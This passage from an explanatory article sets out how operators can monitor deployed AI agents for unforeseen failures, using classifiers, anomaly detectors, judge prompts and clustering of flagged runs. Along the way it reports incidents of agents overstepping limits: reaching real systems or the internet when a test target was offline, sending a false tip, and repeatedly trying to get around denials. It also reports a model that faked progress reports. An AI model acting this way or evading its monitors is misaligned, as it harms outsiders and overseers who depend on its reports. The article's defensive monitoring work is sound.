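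Google's system also has detectors for risks listed by the security foundation OWASP. They cover misuse of tools, abuse of identities and privileges, failures that spread from one agent to another, and agents that abandon their assigned role. These detectors depend on known harms, although some of the categories are broad enough to include new variants. The statistical pass does not need a description of the harm, so it is the layer most likely to detect a new one. Google also plans to let customers write their own detectors in natural language and test them on past traffic. This would help customers respond quickly to a new failure, but only after they had discovered it.

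In OpenAI's internal system, as of October 2026, activation probes come first, followed by a model reviewer, an investigating agent and human response. The probes learn from labelled examples, so the system starts by looking for known harms. The reviewer and the investigating agent can draw on a language model's general knowledge, and an investigator that gathers further evidence might well recognise a new kind of failure. But if the later layers read only what the probes select, they never see a failure that the probes don't flag. Google's design could similarly miss failures that are statistically ordinary, such as a payment to the wrong supplier in an otherwise normal run.

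An example with invented rates shows how much the arrangement matters. Suppose an operator has 100 failures of familiar kinds and 100 unforeseen ones. The harm classifier flags 80% of the familiar failures, 4% of the unforeseen ones and 0.1% of harmless runs. The anomaly detector flags 50%, 40% and 1%. A language model then reads the flagged runs and recognises 90% of the familiar failures and 50% of the unforeseen ones among them. The table assumes that the detectors' errors are independent.

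| Runs sent to the reviewer | Familiar failures confirmed | Unforeseen failures confirmed | Harmless runs to read, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the classifier | 72 | 2 | 1,000 |
| Flagged by the anomaly detector | 45 | 20 | 10,000 |
| Flagged by either | 81 | 21 | 11,000 |
| Flagged by both | 36 | 1 | 10 |

Requiring both detectors to flag an item almost eliminates false alarms, but it also removes nearly all the benefit of having an anomaly detector. Sending the reviewer everything that either detector flags works best here, though it means much more reading. Keeping the alarms separate also avoids a problem with the weighted sum in MOOD, where a confident "safe" rating from the guard model can cancel a large anomaly score.

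Even in the best arrangement, the reviewer misses half of the unforeseen failures it reads. If it recognised 80% of them, the number confirmed would rise from 21 to 34. The wording of its instructions therefore deserves as much attention as the detectors. A reviewer given only a list of forbidden actions may miss a failure that is not on the list, as the judge did in the git log case. For runs that the anomaly detector selects, it would be better to ask the reviewer what made the run unusual, whether the user's request explains it, and whether the user would object if they saw every step. Telling the reviewer which measurements caused the alarm would also help, because the unusual step may be one of hundreds.

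### Responding to an alarm

The two kinds of alarm need different responses. A harm classifier with very few false positives can block an action before it runs. Anthropic's newest classifier for evaluations blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person when a model aggressively probes its environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly obtains internet access.

Auto mode responds more mildly: it denies the action, tells the agent why, and lets it try something else. After three denials in a row, the user has to decide whether to continue. In a small number of replays from the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 usually stopped attacking the real target after a denial, while Claude Mythos 5 often tried similar actions and was denied again. Repeated attempts to get around a block are a warning sign, so a monitor should count denials over the whole run.

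Most anomaly alarms will be false when failures are rare, so ending a task at every alarm would make the agent unusable. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent continue with reversible steps and hold the rest until someone has reviewed the alarm. For example, an agent that triggers an alarm while reading files could keep reading but would need approval to send an email or delete a record. For low-stakes work, reviewing alarms at the end of the day may be enough. The main benefit is then learning about a new kind of failure before it happens many more times.

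Developers should also avoid rewarding an agent for escaping its monitor. Before using its real-time classifier during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, Anthropic modified the classifier so that the model would have no incentive to evade it. A company can create the same problem by training its next agent on deployment runs that triggered no alarm.

### Finding new failure types among flagged runs

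An operator cannot tell from a single strange run whether there is a new type of failure. Reviewers need to find similar runs, and they usually have far more alarms than they can read. Operators can have a language model summarise each flagged run, then convert the summaries into embeddings and group those that are close together. The model then names each group, and reviewers read a few runs from each.

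Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, analyses conversations with Claude in this way and arranges the groups in a hierarchy. It helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, although no individual conversation clearly broke the rules. In 2025, Anthropic described hierarchical summarisation, a related method for agents that operate a computer. A model summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries, which can reveal a harmful pattern, such as a click farm, even when every step looks harmless.

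Both methods depend on what the summaries include. The summarising model may leave out a step that looks routine, and no later stage can recover it from the summary. Operators can reduce this risk by asking for specific details in every summary, such as which files the agent changed, what it sent outside and how its final message compares with its tool results.

Reviewers can also miss rare failures that are grouped with many harmless runs. Suppose a group of 50 flagged runs contains two failures. Someone who reads three runs at random has a 12% chance of seeing at least one failure, and someone who reads ten has a 36% chance. Reviewers should therefore read the runs furthest from the centre of each group as well as the typical ones. They should also read runs that fit into no group, because a new type of failure may have happened only once.

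Another way to select cases is by how people react to them. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had language models search ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user was becoming more upset or frustrated. The models then looked for anything ChatGPT had done wrong that might have caused this, without being given a list of failures, and grouped the problems they found. Conversations with worsening sentiment were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's written rules for its models' behaviour.

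Some of the failures would have been hard to detect from ChatGPT's replies alone. In one case, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data, but the macro deleted entire rows. The user's surprised reply revealed the mistake. In another, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work in the background and invented progress reports, and a judge model detected contradictions among its statements.

As a check, Sheahan compared the groups for different models and found differences that users and OpenAI's tests had already identified, such as GPT-5's cooler tone. The method can therefore find known problems without being given them in advance, which makes it more plausible that it can find unknown ones. More capable judges also did better. On a test set of harmless and problematic behaviour, GPT-5 had a higher F1 score than the older reasoning models o3 and o1, mainly because it found more of the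 real problems. GPT-5's precision would be lower on normal traffic, which contains a smaller share of problems than the test set.

Sheahan studied conversations, but an agent that works alone for hours may have no user present to react. Operators could use other signs of dissatisfaction, such as a reversed change, a reopened support ticket or a task that somebody redid by hand. These signs would not reveal failures that nobody notices or many harms to outsiders. In one of Sheahan's cases, ChatGPT helped with what may have been a romance scam. The judge found it only because the messages meant for the victim were so emotional that they looked like user distress, which Sheahan calls a fortunate catch.

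### From an anomaly to a label

After people have confirmed a new type of failure, an operator can turn it into a known one in five steps.

1. Name the failure and write a definition that settles borderline cases. If an agent has copied an official repair from a project's history, for example, the definition has to state whether reading the history for other purposes is allowed.
2. Give the definition to a prompted judge and search the stored runs. The judge can start work immediately because it needs no labelled examples. In the git log case, a written report of the behaviour was enough.
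3. Have people check the matches, and use the confirmed ones as labelled failures. Collect harmless runs on the same tasks too, so that the classifier does not learn to recognise the task.
4. Retrain the harm classifier, reset its threshold and test it again on the older failure types. If there are too few real examples, generate variations on them, but keep some real ones for testing.
5. Add the harmless runs that caused false alarms to the anomaly detector's reference set and refit it. Then score all known failures again to make sure that the detector has not learned to accept them.

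The search in the second step can use a low-compute filter before the judge, as Anthropic's sweep did. The filter should be loose, because any run it excludes is left out of the rest of the cycle. Including a few known cases without telling the people who run the search is also useful, because if the search misses them, its other results are not reliable. Anthropic's sweep found all four known incidents, which was a useful check, although the company had designed the search with those incidents in mind.

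People can make serious mistakes when deciding which alarms are false. While checking reinforcement learning environments, Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct alarms as false positives, which kept flawed environments in training longer than they should have been. By spring 2026, the company was producing new environments faster than its systems could vet them. It froze changes for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated the flagged ones only after repairs. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing an alarm.

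Wrongly dismissing an alarm does more damage if the run is then added to the reference set, because similar failures may no longer trigger an alarm. A second person should therefore check runs before they are added, at least when they involve money, credentials or outside systems. Keeping a dated list of additions also lets the operator remove any that are later found to be harmful.

The whole cycle can be fairly quick. Anthropic identified the first three incidents on July 24 and had announced its new real-time classifier by August 31. In the meantime, an operator may be able to prevent the failure directly. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, no longer enables internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has switched off live internet access in all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

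### Choosing a system

The first step is to write down what the agent is allowed to do, whichever detectors the operator chooses. A list of forbidden actions tends to have gaps. According to Bot Mutiny, the instructions for the model that sent the false tip prohibited purchases, logins, new accounts, personal data and destructive submissions, but not form submissions in general. A list of permitted actions would have excluded them by default.

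Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to state the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries in every prompt and to give the same information to a monitor that can stop the run. Such a monitor needs no labels or statistics to catch unforeseen actions that cross a stated boundary, but it cannot catch harm within the permitted scope, such as a false report about assigned work. Fixed checks on required results can catch some of this harm. In Dubey's experiments, two simple rules caught far more failures than the statistical monitor.

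The choice of detectors then depends mainly on how many labelled failures the operator has and how varied the agent's work is.

| | Narrow agent | General agent |
|---|---|---|
| No labelled failures | Anomaly detector fitted to checked runs, with a prompted judge to read its alarms | Prompted judge, with anomaly scores only for a few risky kinds of action |
| Many labelled failures | Harm classifier and anomaly detector, each with its own share of reviews | Harm classifier as the main detector, with anomaly scores by task type and grouping of flagged runs |

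An operator can measure how varied an agent's work is by fitting an anomaly detector to several weeks of checked runs, setting its threshold to flag 1% of other runs from the same weeks, and applying it to harmless runs from the following week. If it flags 1% or 2% of them, the checked runs cover most of the agent's work and the agent counts as narrow. If it flags 10%, the agent keeps meeting new tasks, and the operator should treat it as general even if its job description sounds specific. The test has to use the same agent model throughout, because an upgrade alone can raise the false positive rate.

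Without labelled failures, people have to start by reading runs. A random sample gives a first estimate of how often the agent fails and supplies the first trusted runs for the reference set. The operator can then divide later reviews between runs picked by each detector and runs picked at random. With 200 reviews a week, for example, it might read the 100 runs with the highest anomaly scores, 60 that the prompted judge flagged and 40 chosen at random. The random runs are worth including because only they can reveal failures that both detectors miss.

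Every confirmed failure from these reviews becomes a labeled example. A handful of examples is too few to train a reliable classifier from scratch, so at this stage it makes more sense to add a description of the failure to the judge's policy. The examples can also help calibrate the anomaly detector, as in Chen and colleagues' tests.

An operator with many labels should start with a harm classifier, because it is better at catching known failures. Before adding an anomaly detector, the operator should withhold each failure type from training in turn and measure the classifier's recall on that type at a tolerable false positive rate. This shows which types the classifier misses when it has no examples of them. If the anomaly detector catches some of these types without increasing the total number of reviews, the operator should give it a share of the reviews. If it catches none, collecting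 more varied labels would probably help more, as it did in MOOD.

Anomaly detection is most likely to work for a narrow agent, such as one that processes invoices with five tools. The operator can measure details that matter for the task, such as whether the recipient's account number has appeared before, and can check nearly every kind of normal run. The operator should start with simple statistics like the number of steps.

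A general agent produces far more benign novelty. The model that sent the false tip was doing tasks on randomly selected web pages, so almost every run involved a subject that was new to the monitor. A detector based on the content of those pages would raise alarms constantly. A better detector would measure actions that should be rare in any task, such as using a new credential, sending data to an outside address or writing to files outside the working folder. A prompted judge can then compare the action with the user's request.

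Operators can also select runs by their circumstances. In three of the four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September, the agent had trouble reaching its intended target before it turned to real systems. Anthropic warns evaluators that agents often look for other ways to complete a challenge when the target is offline or the task is impossible. An operator of a general agent could therefore prioritize runs in which a tool is unavailable, a permission is missing or the same step has failed several times. This assumes only that an agent is more likely to do something unexpected when it cannot proceed in the normal way, so the operator does not have to predict what it will do.

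The operator should record whether each confirmed failure was first found by a rule, the classifier, the anomaly detector, a random audit, a user or an outsider. If the anomaly detector has produced hundreds of false alarms in six months while users and random audits found every new failure type, the operator should shift the detector's share of review effort to random audits or better measurements.
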